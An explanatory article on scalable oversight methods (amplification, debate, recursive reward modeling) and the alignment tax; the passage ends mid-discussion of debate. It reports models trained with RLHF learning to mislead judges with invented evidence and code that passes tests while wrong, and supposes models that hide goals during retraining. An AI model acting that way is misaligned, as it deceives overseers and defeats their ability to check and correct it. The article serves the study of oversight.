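# Scalable oversight methods as both safety methods and capability methods

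## Training signals, scalable oversight and the alignment tax

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising an AI system whose work its supervisors could not do, and perhaps could not even check, on their own. The term also covers proposed methods for solving the problem, most of which give a weaker judge help from other AI systems. Their inventors had safety in mind, because a system whose work nobody can check may be pursuing something other than what its developers want. But developers train AI systems largely by judging their output, so a better way to judge difficult work is also a better way to train systems to do it. Researchers disagree about whether work on these methods is safety research, research into more powerful AI, or both.

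In this debate, *alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. *Capability* means what the system can do at its best, whatever its goal.

### Where a training signal comes from

Developers build a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large amount of text. It gains a lot of knowledge this way, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions. A pretrained model may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because web pages often contain such lists. Developers therefore train it further on the behavior they want, a stage called fine-tuning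 or post-training.

Fine-tuning needs a training signal, meaning the labels, comparisons or rewards from which the model learns. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, such as playing Go, a short program can supply it by checking who won. Most useful tasks have no such check, so people demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Other tasks are "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these or tell whether somebody else has done them well. Economic growth over several years might show whether a policy was good, but that is far too slow for training.

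*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model answers questions about it honestly. Automatic tests would help, but only with faults that somebody thought to test for.

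Part of this has already happened. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, and quotes an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the changes that coding agents proposed in popular open-source projects, although maintainers may have looked at some of them without leaving a comment. The problem so far is mostly volume, and Bodkin and colleagues expect the quantity of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does. An expert with enough time could still judge much of this code, whereas Burns and colleagues had in mind code that even an expert could not judge.

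### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for work that people can judge but cannot easily specify. In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A model that only imitates examples learns what its demonstrators did. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that learning from its own scored attempts can lead a model to a strategy that appears in no demonstration. Training will reinforce that strategy if it scores well.

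Ouyang and colleagues used RLHF to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, into an assistant they named InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The feedback procedure proper then had three steps:

1. The contractors compared several outputs for the same prompt and ranked them, over a set of about 33,000 prompts.
2. The team trained a reward model on these rankings. A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and predicts how highly a human judge would rate the answer.
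3. The language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores.

In the last step, the reward model replaces the contractors, so nobody has to read the answers, which makes the procedure affordable. It also worked so well that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

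*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes the reward model as learning what the user wants and the other model as learning how to achieve it. The paper assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate a result than to produce it. Where that holds, users can train a system to do things they could not do themselves. The arrangement is of no use where users cannot evaluate the result either, and the paper gives machine code as an example.

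Training raises approval, which tracks good work only as far as the judges can recognize it. To measure the gap between approval and correctness, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, applied RLHF to one small model that answered questions about long passages and another that wrote programs. They then asked people to mark the outputs right or wrong within three minutes for the passages and ten for the programs. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With a reward model built for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reading model had learned to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model, which was rewarded in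 training when a program passed two simple tests, produced less readable code that could pass all of the evaluators' own tests and still be wrong.

This is a case of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. The models were small (7 billion parameters) and the judges were short of time, so we can infer little from the figures about what a patient expert would miss. However, any judge reviewing a million lines of code would also be short of time. The poor judging taught the models to mislead people and didn't make them any better at reading or programming.

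### Helping the judge

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, in the form of labels, reward signals or critiques, that stays effective after the models reach broadly human-level performance. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more briefly as a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one.

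- Iterated amplification, from Christiano and colleagues, trains a model on answers that a person produces with the help of copies of that same model, and then repeats the process with the improved model.
- Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced in *AI safety via debate* (2018), trains two models to argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge.
- Recursive reward modeling, from Leike and colleagues, uses the models from one round of training to help people judge the models of the next.
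- Weak-to-strong generalization is the name Burns and colleagues gave to an effect: a strong model that learns from a weaker supervisor's labels performs better than the supervisor.

Burns and colleagues distinguish their approach, weak-to-strong generalization, from scalable oversight in the strict sense. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are all meant to improve the judge. In weak-to-strong generalization, the judge stays weak, and the aim is to get the strong model to do well despite the faulty labels.

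In a debate about the million lines of code, one model might claim that the program is safe, and its opponent might point to a line that sends customer records to an outside address. The reviewer can read that line even though she can't read the whole program.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Training can improve a model by giving it a new ability or by bringing out one it already had. The second is called elicitation, and Burns and colleagues hope to rely on it. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. The weak supervisor would then need only to elicit that representation.

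Bowman and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task if some modest intervention, such as fine-tuning on a moderate amount of good data, would make it perform well. They call it *misaligned* if it is capable in this sense but still performs badly when simply asked to do the task. By these definitions, a method that only elicits abilities the model already has improves its alignment without changing its capability. A customer who wanted working software would still consider the software improved.

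Researchers can test whether training added a new ability or made an existing one more reliable by giving the model many tries at each problem before that training. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the term "capability expansion" only for problems that the trained model solves and the original could not solve in any number of attempts, and counts every other gain as reliability. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a small test of this kind, using 29 grade-school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each, and succeeded about 24% of the time on a single random try. Longer training did seem to add some modest new ability.

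Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the model can already do before training. If the model already produces some complete solutions, reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. If it has mastered each step but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to do so, provided it occasionally succeeds. In Qu's experiments with small models, some could reliably perform every step but learned nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a full solution and so were never rewarded. A modest number of worked examples enabled them to start learning.

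A program can check the answers to these tasks, which matters when extending the results to harder work. A correct answer that appears one time in four is of little use to someone who cannot tell which of the four it is. So even pure elicitation needs a judge who can recognize good work, and no such judge is available for the hardest tasks.

### The alignment tax

Judging takes money and time, and it sometimes makes the resulting model worse at other things. An entry by markovial and Dakara on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, describes the *alignment tax* as the extra money, developer time and computing power an aligned system needs compared with an unaligned one, plus any performance it loses. They expect the tax to fall between two extremes. If there were no tax, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, alignment would destroy all of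 the system's performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none.

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, divides the alignment tax into worse performance, higher development costs and delayed release. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He also suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computation needed to make up for it. For example, if an aligned model must always produce two answers and keep the better one to match its unaligned counterpart, the performance tax is 100%.

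The performance tax has a simple formula, which *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes as

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\text{before}) - \Phi(\text{after}),$$

where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests, before and after safety training. If the score goes up, the tax is negative, and alignment has paid for itself. The answer depends a good deal on what Φ contains. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They removed most of it by mixing some of the original pretraining back in. But on the requests that customers actually sent, people much preferred InstructGPT, so Leike regards the tax on usability as strongly negative.

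Some studies still find an alignment tax. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026), training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for helpfulness raised its alignment score by 3.76 points but lowered its average on five general tests by 5.35. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), concludes that results vary with the training and testing protocol, and that nobody should assume a loss of usefulness is unavoidable.

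An alignment method is *competitive* if developers give up little or nothing by using it, compared with the best approach that doesn't use it. Developers are more likely to adopt such a method, a point *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) makes about safety techniques in general.

### One signal, two uses

Suppose the model gives the reviewer two versions of her million-line program. Both pass every automatic test, but one leaks customer records. She cannot choose between them on her own, and a reward model trained on her guesses would be useless for telling them apart. If an assistant finds the leak, she marks the other version as better, and that comparison goes into the training data along with thousands like it.

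On one reading, she has made the model safer. It had been producing code that only looked right. Training no longer rewards that and instead pushes the model toward what the user intended, in cases where nobody could previously have caught the difference.

On the other reading, she has helped make the model a better programmer. Its next version writes software with fewer serious faults, so the company can use more of it. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, makes the commercial case while barely mentioning alignment. It argues that agents write code faster than people can review it, so the queue grows, and that other agents should therefore do the reviewing. People would step in only when an agent reports uncertainty or a change exceeds a set risk threshold.

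The comparison she recorded shows which version is better, but not why the model wrote the worse one. The model may already have been able to write the sound version, in which case her judgment changed how it used that ability, or it may have lacked the ability, in which case her judgment helped the model gain it.

From the start, Christiano and colleagues gave both a capability reason and a safety reason for extending the training signal to harder tasks. Machine learning could then take on work that people can neither do nor judge, and developers could specify complex goals properly instead of optimizing a crude substitute. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would leave AI systems limited only by the models and our ability to train them, "not the supervisory signal".

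If the method also has a low or negative alignment tax, even a developer who cares nothing for safety has a reason to use it, which is what someone worried about unaligned systems would want. But using it gives that developer, and every competitor, a more powerful model.

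## Why the designers wanted competitive methods

The researchers who designed scalable oversight reasoned that a safe method protects nobody if it puts the developers who use it at too great a disadvantage, because some other developer will skip it and build the more powerful system. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the papers that introduced amplification and debate, made this argument in *Directions and desiderata for AI control*. He ran OpenAI's language model alignment team before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan 2021).

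### Christiano's argument

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose nobody knows how to build AI that is both safe and as efficient as the alternatives. Anyone who wants reliable control over a system must then accept a less efficient one.
2. Developers differ in how much risk they will take. By default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe, or perhaps from somebody who actually wants unaligned AI.
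3. A careful developer cannot prevent this alone. Its own systems may be safe, but the dangerous ones will come from somebody else.
4. Preventing it takes coordination, such as laws that require spending on alignment or restrict which systems developers may deploy. Such laws are hard to enforce within one country. Between countries it is harder still, since a country that holds back its AI industry may fall behind a less prudent one.
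5. Society will pay some price for alignment, but the higher the price, the harder the coordination. Researchers should therefore try to bring the price down.

Someone on the Effective Altruism Forum compared this plan to starting a company that makes extremely safe cars, which would be wasted effort if the cars didn't sell. Christiano answered that consumers care somewhat about safety, that legislators may regulate it, and that the few leading developers might all invest in it if the cost is low enough. But however much people care about safety, nobody will drive a safe car if nobody knows how to build one.

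Persuasion or law can make developers willing to accept the alignment tax, and technical research can reduce it. Progress on either approach makes the other less urgent. Christiano added that if the leading developers are willing to invest in safety, the world might survive a loss of efficiency about as large as their lead. For example, if careful developers are a year ahead and oversight delays them by six months, they still finish first.

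Leike and colleagues, most of them at Google's laboratory DeepMind, also wanted a competitive method when they proposed recursive reward modeling. They wanted a solution to be scalable, pragmatic and "economical". By "economical" they meant that training aligned agents should have no drawbacks in cost or performance compared with other ways of training agents. They wanted to remove the incentive to create unaligned agents.

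Leike and colleagues also explained why reward modeling might meet this standard. A separate reward model spares users from rating everything the agent does, and it lets a developer plug in a more capable agent whenever one becomes available. Progress in reinforcement learning would then benefit aligned systems as well as unaligned ones. Their list of open problems included whether users could afford to give enough feedback.

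### When the tax would matter

Christiano's second step matters only if the most efficient systems end up with the most influence, and that depends on how AI develops. If the first project to build a sufficiently powerful system could use it to get permanently ahead of everyone else, the project would need to be competitive only until then. Christiano expects more gradual progress, with human-level AI arriving in a world that slightly weaker systems have already transformed, so having it will give only a modest advantage. Aligned systems would then have to remain competitive with unaligned ones for a long time. He has said that competitive pressure, "in some sense, is the only reason there's a problem".

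Others think the alignment tax may not be the main difficulty. In *Vivek Hebbar's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the Alignment Forum, Hebbar sorts possible situations by how much extra computing power an aligned system would need. At one end, nobody knows how to build an aligned system, or it takes between a hundred and 10²⁵ times as much computation as an unaligned one. Hebbar says alignment "isn't solved" in these cases. In others, the overhead is between 1% and a hundredfold, and several developers keep competing.

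Christiano's argument is strongest in that last situation. Someone who believes we are already in it might say that alignment is easy and the problem is incentives. Someone who believes we are still moving toward it, having started with no idea how to align AI, has two hard problems to solve. The first is finding a method that works, and the second is either making its overhead very low or getting developers to coordinate.

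Developers may also not respond to less burdensome safety measures in the way the argument requires. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* warns that a common assumption, that developers choose measures by weighing the added safety against the burden, need not hold. If a company adopts a measure because the law requires it, reducing the burden may change little. If the company rejects it because management doesn't believe in the risk, reducing the burden may not be enough either, unless the measure also improves the product.

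### Training and performance competitiveness

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) distinguishes two ways a method can be competitive. A method has *training competitiveness* if a team with a reasonable lead could carry out the training procedure without losing the whole lead. It has *performance competitiveness* if the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged each proposal on both, and also on two aspects of safety: whether the training objective is one we would want a model to pursue, and whether the model ends up pursuing it.

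*Imitative amplification*, a version of iterated amplification that trains the model purely by imitation, might pass one test and fail the other. With unlimited training, the model's answers would approach those of an enormous tree of people consulting one another. Hubinger thinks imitating human language could be an efficient enough way to learn tasks that consist mainly of thinking, such as general decision-making, though not fine motor control. So the training may well be affordable for such tasks.

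But the result would be only as good as the tree of people. If a hard problem takes a flash of insight and nobody can break it into smaller questions, the tree may never solve it. The developer would then have kept its lead but ended up with a system that can't do the job.

Reinforcement learning could have the opposite problem. An agent that learns by acting in a sufficiently rich environment might acquire every skill its developers want, but collecting that experience may be very expensive, especially if the agent has to act in the real world. Designing the environment so that the agent learns safe behavior could add to the expense. Hubinger points out that this expense wouldn't be a competitive disadvantage if nothing cheaper produced powerful systems, since everyone would have to pay for reinforcement learning anyway.

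Hubinger's standard for training is looser than that of Leike and colleagues, who wanted no drawbacks at all. It allows a method to take extra time or resources as long as the careful team is far enough ahead to use it without falling behind. A team with no lead would need a method that takes nothing extra.

### Kokotajlo's dilemma

In his 2019 forum post *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects that the way a developer has to apply these methods will make them either uncompetitive or unsafe. *Prosaic* alignment, which includes debate and amplification, tries to make AI safe with the methods that developers already use. He assumes that the most powerful AI will come from the best algorithms, trained toward the best objectives on the best data or in the best environments, and that a system missing any of these will be much weaker.

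Suppose, he writes, that the best known route to general intelligence is to evolve neural networks in a large collection of video games. A developer who wants to use debate then has two options:

- **Train a system on debate from scratch.** It gets the best algorithm but not the best environment, because debates with human judges have replaced the games. It will be worse at getting to the truth about difficult subjects than a system that grew up on the games, if it can debate them at all.
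- **Train on the games first and retrain the system to debate afterwards.** It will be as capable as its rivals, but by then it may have goals of its own that nobody intended. It may also understand enough to behave well during retraining while keeping those goals.

On this view, a developer who wants a competitive system has to create a misaligned one on purpose and then hope to fix it.

People have disputed different parts of the assumption. One reply is that language may be enough. On this view, text contains so much structure that a model could learn from it all the high-level thinking anyone needs, and what it couldn't learn, such as precise movement, wouldn't matter much. If the main job of the first very advanced system is to help build the next one, a system trained only on language might do that job competitively. A scheme such as amplification could then start from the best available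 data. The person who made this reply thought the claim was probably true, but admitted that supporters of amplification and debate seldom state it.

Another reply is that the developer can train for both purposes at once. As an agent learns to play a game, for example, a second model learns to answer questions about everything the agent knows, and every training step improves both. The answers can then help people supervise the agent before it has time to develop unwanted goals. Kokotajlo asked whether AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the strategy game StarCraft, would have become as good if it had also had to answer questions. The reply was that nobody knew, but that it probably would have with careful training. A model that does both should need to be only slightly larger than one that only plays, since it only has to report what it already knows, and finding it should take only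 slightly more training.

Joint training would remove much of the dilemma if it worked with only that much overhead. But a skeptic in a later discussion pointed out that designing a version that keeps the agent both aligned and competitive may be as hard as the original alignment problem.

The third reply is that the most advanced systems may not be agents with goals. John Maxwell, another participant, argued that progress might come from systems that learn to predict text. Kokotajlo doubted that such systems would reliably turn out harmless, but he softened the post to allow for that possibility. In a later comment, he conceded that pretrained language models had probably turned out fine in practice and that he had doubted this too much.

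Developers took something like his second option when they applied RLHF to pretrained language models, but those models were less dangerous than the game-playing agent in his example. His concession applies to pretrained models, but a developer who puts a model through long reinforcement learning before applying any oversight is back in the situation he described.

Kokotajlo also distinguished two ways a safe method can fall behind an unsafe one. A safe method is *resource-competitive* if it needs about the same resources as the unsafe one, and *date-competitive* if it becomes available at about the same time. He worried more about safe methods arriving late. If a safe method needs ten times the resources, anyone willing to commit them can still use it, but if it arrives two years late, everybody has only the unsafe method until then.

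### Whether the tax can reach zero

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues that trade-offs between safety and capability are inevitable. Testing a system before release takes staff and computing power that could have gone into the next system. Past a certain point, more testing makes the system safer but no more capable. Similarly, a system that waits for people to study its plans and carries out only those they understand will be slower than one that acts on its own, and it will have to give up some good plans. These examples do not prove that every method involves a trade-off, but it is hard to think of one that would need neither testing nor human attention.

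We can put the general reason in a formula. Let *A* be all the systems a developer could build with a given budget, *S* those among them that people have good reason to trust, and *U* a measure of how useful a system is. Then

$$\max_{s \in S} U(s) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A} U(a), \qquad \text{because } S \subseteq A.$$

A trustworthy system can at best be as useful as the most useful system of any kind. A participant in a forum discussion of amplification used similar reasoning to estimate the tax. He compared how long OpenAI would take to build human-level AI by the fastest route with how long it would take using a narrow form of amplification, in which all the learning had to be supervised learning that people could trust. He gave a 5% chance that amplification would take at most twice as long, 30% that it would take at most ten times as long, and 60% that it would take at most a hundred times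 as long. Christiano was more hopeful. In 2017, he gave a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" that the basic strategy could eventually train safe agents as good as the best agents of a standard reinforcement learning type. All of these estimates are guesses, and the two men were estimating different things.

However, the formula doesn't account for a developer's need to measure usefulness in order to find the most useful system. For work that nobody can judge, a developer without oversight has to search using a substitute for *U*, such as short-term sales or the approval of confused reviewers, and may well end up with a less useful system than a competitor who can measure *U* properly. In that case the tax is negative, even though the inequality still holds.

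Byrnes thinks a proposal can have value even with a positive tax. He would reject one if the safe system could never match an unsafe one, even with more time and money, and would also be too weak to do advanced safety research. Otherwise, he wants the tax as low as possible. Koen Holtman objected that governments mainly need safety measures they can check and enforce, and that the cost to selfish developers is secondary. Byrnes agreed that outsiders should be able to check safety measures, but said that, as with ordinary taxes, more people will pay a compulsory tax of 0.1% than one of 80%. He added that research someone can do in a hidden basement would be especially hard to police.

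Christiano has also argued that working on competitive methods may show how much regulation we need. If aligned AI can't be made competitive, governments should find that out early. But as one critic replied, a failed research program is only weak evidence that it can't be done. The problem may be too hard for the researchers, or they may have chosen the wrong approach or started too soon. Optimists could go on believing in a competitive solution until it was too late to prepare for anything else.

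### Where the requirement becomes a claim about capability

Christiano described an AI system that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Its owners can approve the design and see whether it has good consequences, or they can refuse it and everything else they don't understand, which rules out much of what the system could do for them.

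Owners who always refuse designs incur a heavy alignment tax. They could avoid it by always approving, but they would then have no control. To keep control without the tax, they need a way to tell good designs from bad ones when they cannot follow the argument unaided. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling are supposed to provide this, and the owners' verdicts can then also be used to train a system to design better accelerators.

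A method can be competitive on ordinary tasks without adding new capabilities. People can judge a summary of a news article, so a developer can already train a model to write good summaries. If a model aligned with the method writes them equally well at the same cost, the method is competitive, but the customer gets nothing new.

The comparison is less clear for tasks that have no usable training signal. If rival developers can't train for a task either, an aligned system that fails at it as badly as theirs is technically competitive. But Leike and colleagues wanted more than that. They asked for a method that was economical and would keep working for agents with superhuman performance in many general domains. Together, these requirements mean that an aligned system should perform about as well on tasks people can't judge as it would with ordinary training on tasks they can judge. Ordinary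 training can't produce that performance, so a method that does adds a new ability.

A rival developer may instead have a crude signal. It could train a system to manage an economy by rewarding it for next quarter's growth, and the system might become extremely good at raising that number by means the public would hate. An aligned competitor would have to be as effective while pursuing what people actually want. Oversight then mainly changes the goal and may add little capability, though a government choosing an economic adviser would still consider the aligned system the better product.

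The designers considered performance from the beginning. Leike and colleagues preferred reward modeling to feedback methods that require users to know roughly how to do the task, partly because imitating such users typically does not lead to strongly superhuman performance. Hubinger gave a safety reason for wanting powerful systems. Doing nothing, though perfectly safe, does not stop anyone else from building something dangerous. A safe system helps only if others can copy it, or if it is strong enough to assist with alignment research or give its owners a decisive advantage.

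The size of the capability gain would depend on the version of the method. In the joint training that Kokotajlo's critics suggested, the second model reports only what the agent already knows. This elicitation might let people use and supervise the agent's existing knowledge without adding much to it. Recursive reward modeling is intended to increase capability more, with each round training an agent for a broader and harder task than the last.

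## How amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling extend the training signal

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling all break a judgment that is too hard for one person into smaller judgments that person can make. The first arguments that this could work were theoretical, accompanied by a few toy experiments. Tests with language models and human judges came later.

### Iterated amplification

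In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the model she is training. Christiano and colleagues call the person H and the model X, and they write Amplify(X) for the two working together. The procedure goes like this:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of X answers the subquestion. H can then ask more, using the answers she already has.
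3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns, by ordinary supervised learning, to go straight from the original question to H's final answer.

The process then repeats with the improved X. At first X answers at random, so H gets no help, and X learns only what she can answer alone. Once X has learned that, she can use its help to answer slightly harder questions. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, and this model produces most of the training data.

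One of the test problems shows how the method could let machine learning systems "perform new tasks", the capability reason Christiano and colleagues gave for extending the training signal. The problem uses a permutation of 64 items, which is a rule that assigns each item a different position among the 64. The system has to work out where an item ends up after many applications of the rule.

Suppose the overseer can only look up single steps and join two half-length answers. To find where item 5 goes in two steps, she asks where it goes in one and hears 12. She then asks where 12 goes, hears 40, and reports 40. When X has learned all the two-step answers, the same two subquestions give her the four-step answers, because

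$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k(\sigma^k(x)),$$

where σ is the rule and σᵏ means applying it *k* times. In six idealized rounds, X goes from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and finally 64. The overseer never does anything harder than joining two answers. (The real training ran continuously, without separate rounds, and the overseer added one extra step for odd numbers.)

The other four toy tasks were:

- finding the value of a variable defined through a chain of up to 64 assignments
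- adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern
- finding the distance between two points in a network
- finding the label that belongs to a point's group in a set of separate trees.

Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with supervised learning from the true answers. Amplification solved all five tasks, at most somewhat more slowly than supervised learning. It took about twice as much computation per question, because the overseer and the copies of X had to produce each training answer. But supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed only between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the task.

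However, the overseer in these experiments was a hard-coded program rather than a person. Christiano and colleagues say the experiments therefore provide no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real tasks. The true answers were available for every question, which let the team check the results but also meant that every task could have been trained for in another way. The experiments do support the claim that this kind of training is stable and fairly efficient.

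The paper's example of such a task is comparing two designs for a public transit system. Waiting to see which one works better would take about ten years per example. Instead, the overseer could ask copies of X which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. She could split these into narrower questions about particular routes, construction costs or likely delays. Combining the answers requires value judgments, such as how much disruption a faster route is worth, and X is supposed to learn those judgments along with the facts.

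X learns only from questions and final answers, so it doesn't have to copy the overseer's steps and may find a shortcut that treats the problem as a whole. Hubinger thinks the training needs this kind of compression to be competitive. But he adds that it could make X stronger than the team it was imitating, which is also supposed to check X for deception.

### The likeness to expert iteration

Game-playing programs had already learned in much the same way. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A neural network, called the apprentice, chooses moves quickly, while a search program, called the expert, chooses them slowly by simulating thousands of continuations. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert,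 the expert uses the improved apprentice to decide which moves to examine, and the cycle repeats.

The search guided by a trained apprentice network won 97% of its games against the same search without one, although the network halved its speed. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, also trains a network to predict the results of a search that the network guides, and it became superhuman at all three games. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes this search as a way of improving on the network's own play.

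In amplification, X is the apprentice and the overseer with her copies of X is the expert. Anthony and colleagues explain that the speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how closely the next apprentice approaches the expert. If *V* measures performance, then

$$V(X_{n+1}) - V(X_n) = \underbrace{\big[V(\text{Amplify}(X_n)) - V(X_n)\big]}_{\text{lead of the amplified system}} - \underbrace{\big[V(\text{Amplify}(X_n)) - V(X_{n+1})\big]}_{\text{loss in imitation}}.$$

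The model improves whenever the lead is larger than the loss. The amplified system also needs a lead over X to be a useful overseer, because a person with ten copies of X can't use her answers to correct X unless they are better than the answers X gives alone. If they are better, X can learn from them, so the condition for useful oversight is also the condition for self-improvement. *Confirmation bias* argues more generally that if a weaker system can accurately judge a stronger one, its feedback could be used to improve the stronger one.

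Christiano and colleagues say that if ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the improvement is enough to train on, however inefficient the collaboration. They cite human organizations as evidence that groups can outperform individuals. They also think copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since nobody has to manage their incentives or office politics.

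In Hex, though, the rules determine who won, and the search optimizes for that. Amplification has no such outside measure, so a good answer is whatever the overseer arrives at by splitting the question and combining the results. If she weighs the transit considerations badly, X will learn to do the same, though it may still become far better at estimating costs and delays.

### Debate

Debate does not require a person to think of the right subquestions. In the zero-sum game that Irving and colleagues proposed, two copies of a model each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which copy said the most useful true things. Training consists of many such games, and a reward model can judge most of them to save human time. After training, a user can take the answer and skip the debate, so the finished system need not cost more to run.

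Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. The permutation problem shows why this might be true. Suppose Alice falsely claims that item 5 ends up in position 17 after 64 steps, and the judge can check only one step. Bob disagrees, so Alice must say where the item is after 32 steps. Since her final answer is wrong, she must be wrong about at least one of the halves, and Bob picks a wrong half. Alice then says where the item is at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After six rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the judge looks up. A claim about a million steps would need only about 20 rounds.

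Irving and colleagues generalized this with computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require. They replaced the judge with a program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. A judge working alone can solve the class of problems called P. If one model may propose a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. Adding an opponent who can object, replies to the objections and so on produces statements of the form

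$$\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1.$$

In words, Alice has an opening statement such that, whatever Bob says at each turn, she has a reply that leads the judge H to decide question *q* in her favor. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect debaters can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

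The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge is reliable. But real people tend to favor arguments for what they already believe. The halving trick also fails when the process involves chance, because Alice could choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is wildly improbable. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

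"AI safety via debate" describes debate as nearly equivalent to amplification, since PSPACE can also be defined by recursion of polynomial depth. But debate copes better with many options. If the question is which vacation destination is best, Alice names one and Bob wins if he can name a better one, so a judge who can compare two destinations needs only two statements. An amplified overseer would have to work through the whole list in stages.

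Their experiment used handwritten digits. They first trained a judge, a small neural network, to recognize a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player argued for the correct digit and a liar for a wrong one. The players took turns revealing pixels, and neither could fake a pixel. In the main version, the liar committed to one wrong digit at the start, and the judge chose between the two claims. In a harder version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit.

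| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to one lie in advance made a large difference. This may explain why short debates can work at all, since the honest player has to rebut only that lie. The committed liar still wasn't weak, because the team tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded.

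But the team assigned the roles, so neither player learned to be honest, and both chose pixels with a search program that had full access to the judge. The results suggest that honesty has an advantage when both sides play well, but the experiment didn't test whether two models would discover this through training. The lies that still succeeded mostly passed digits off as 8s or 9s, perhaps because players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player couldn't point to a dark spot that would have been bright in an 8.

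### What later theory repairs

The halving argument works only if Bob knows which half is wrong. With permutations he can work it out, but Alice can choose a problem where he can't. Suppose she claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that it isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but Bob would have to factor the number to know which, and the security of RSA encryption relies on nobody being able to do that efficiently. He therefore has to guess a range, and will probably lose.

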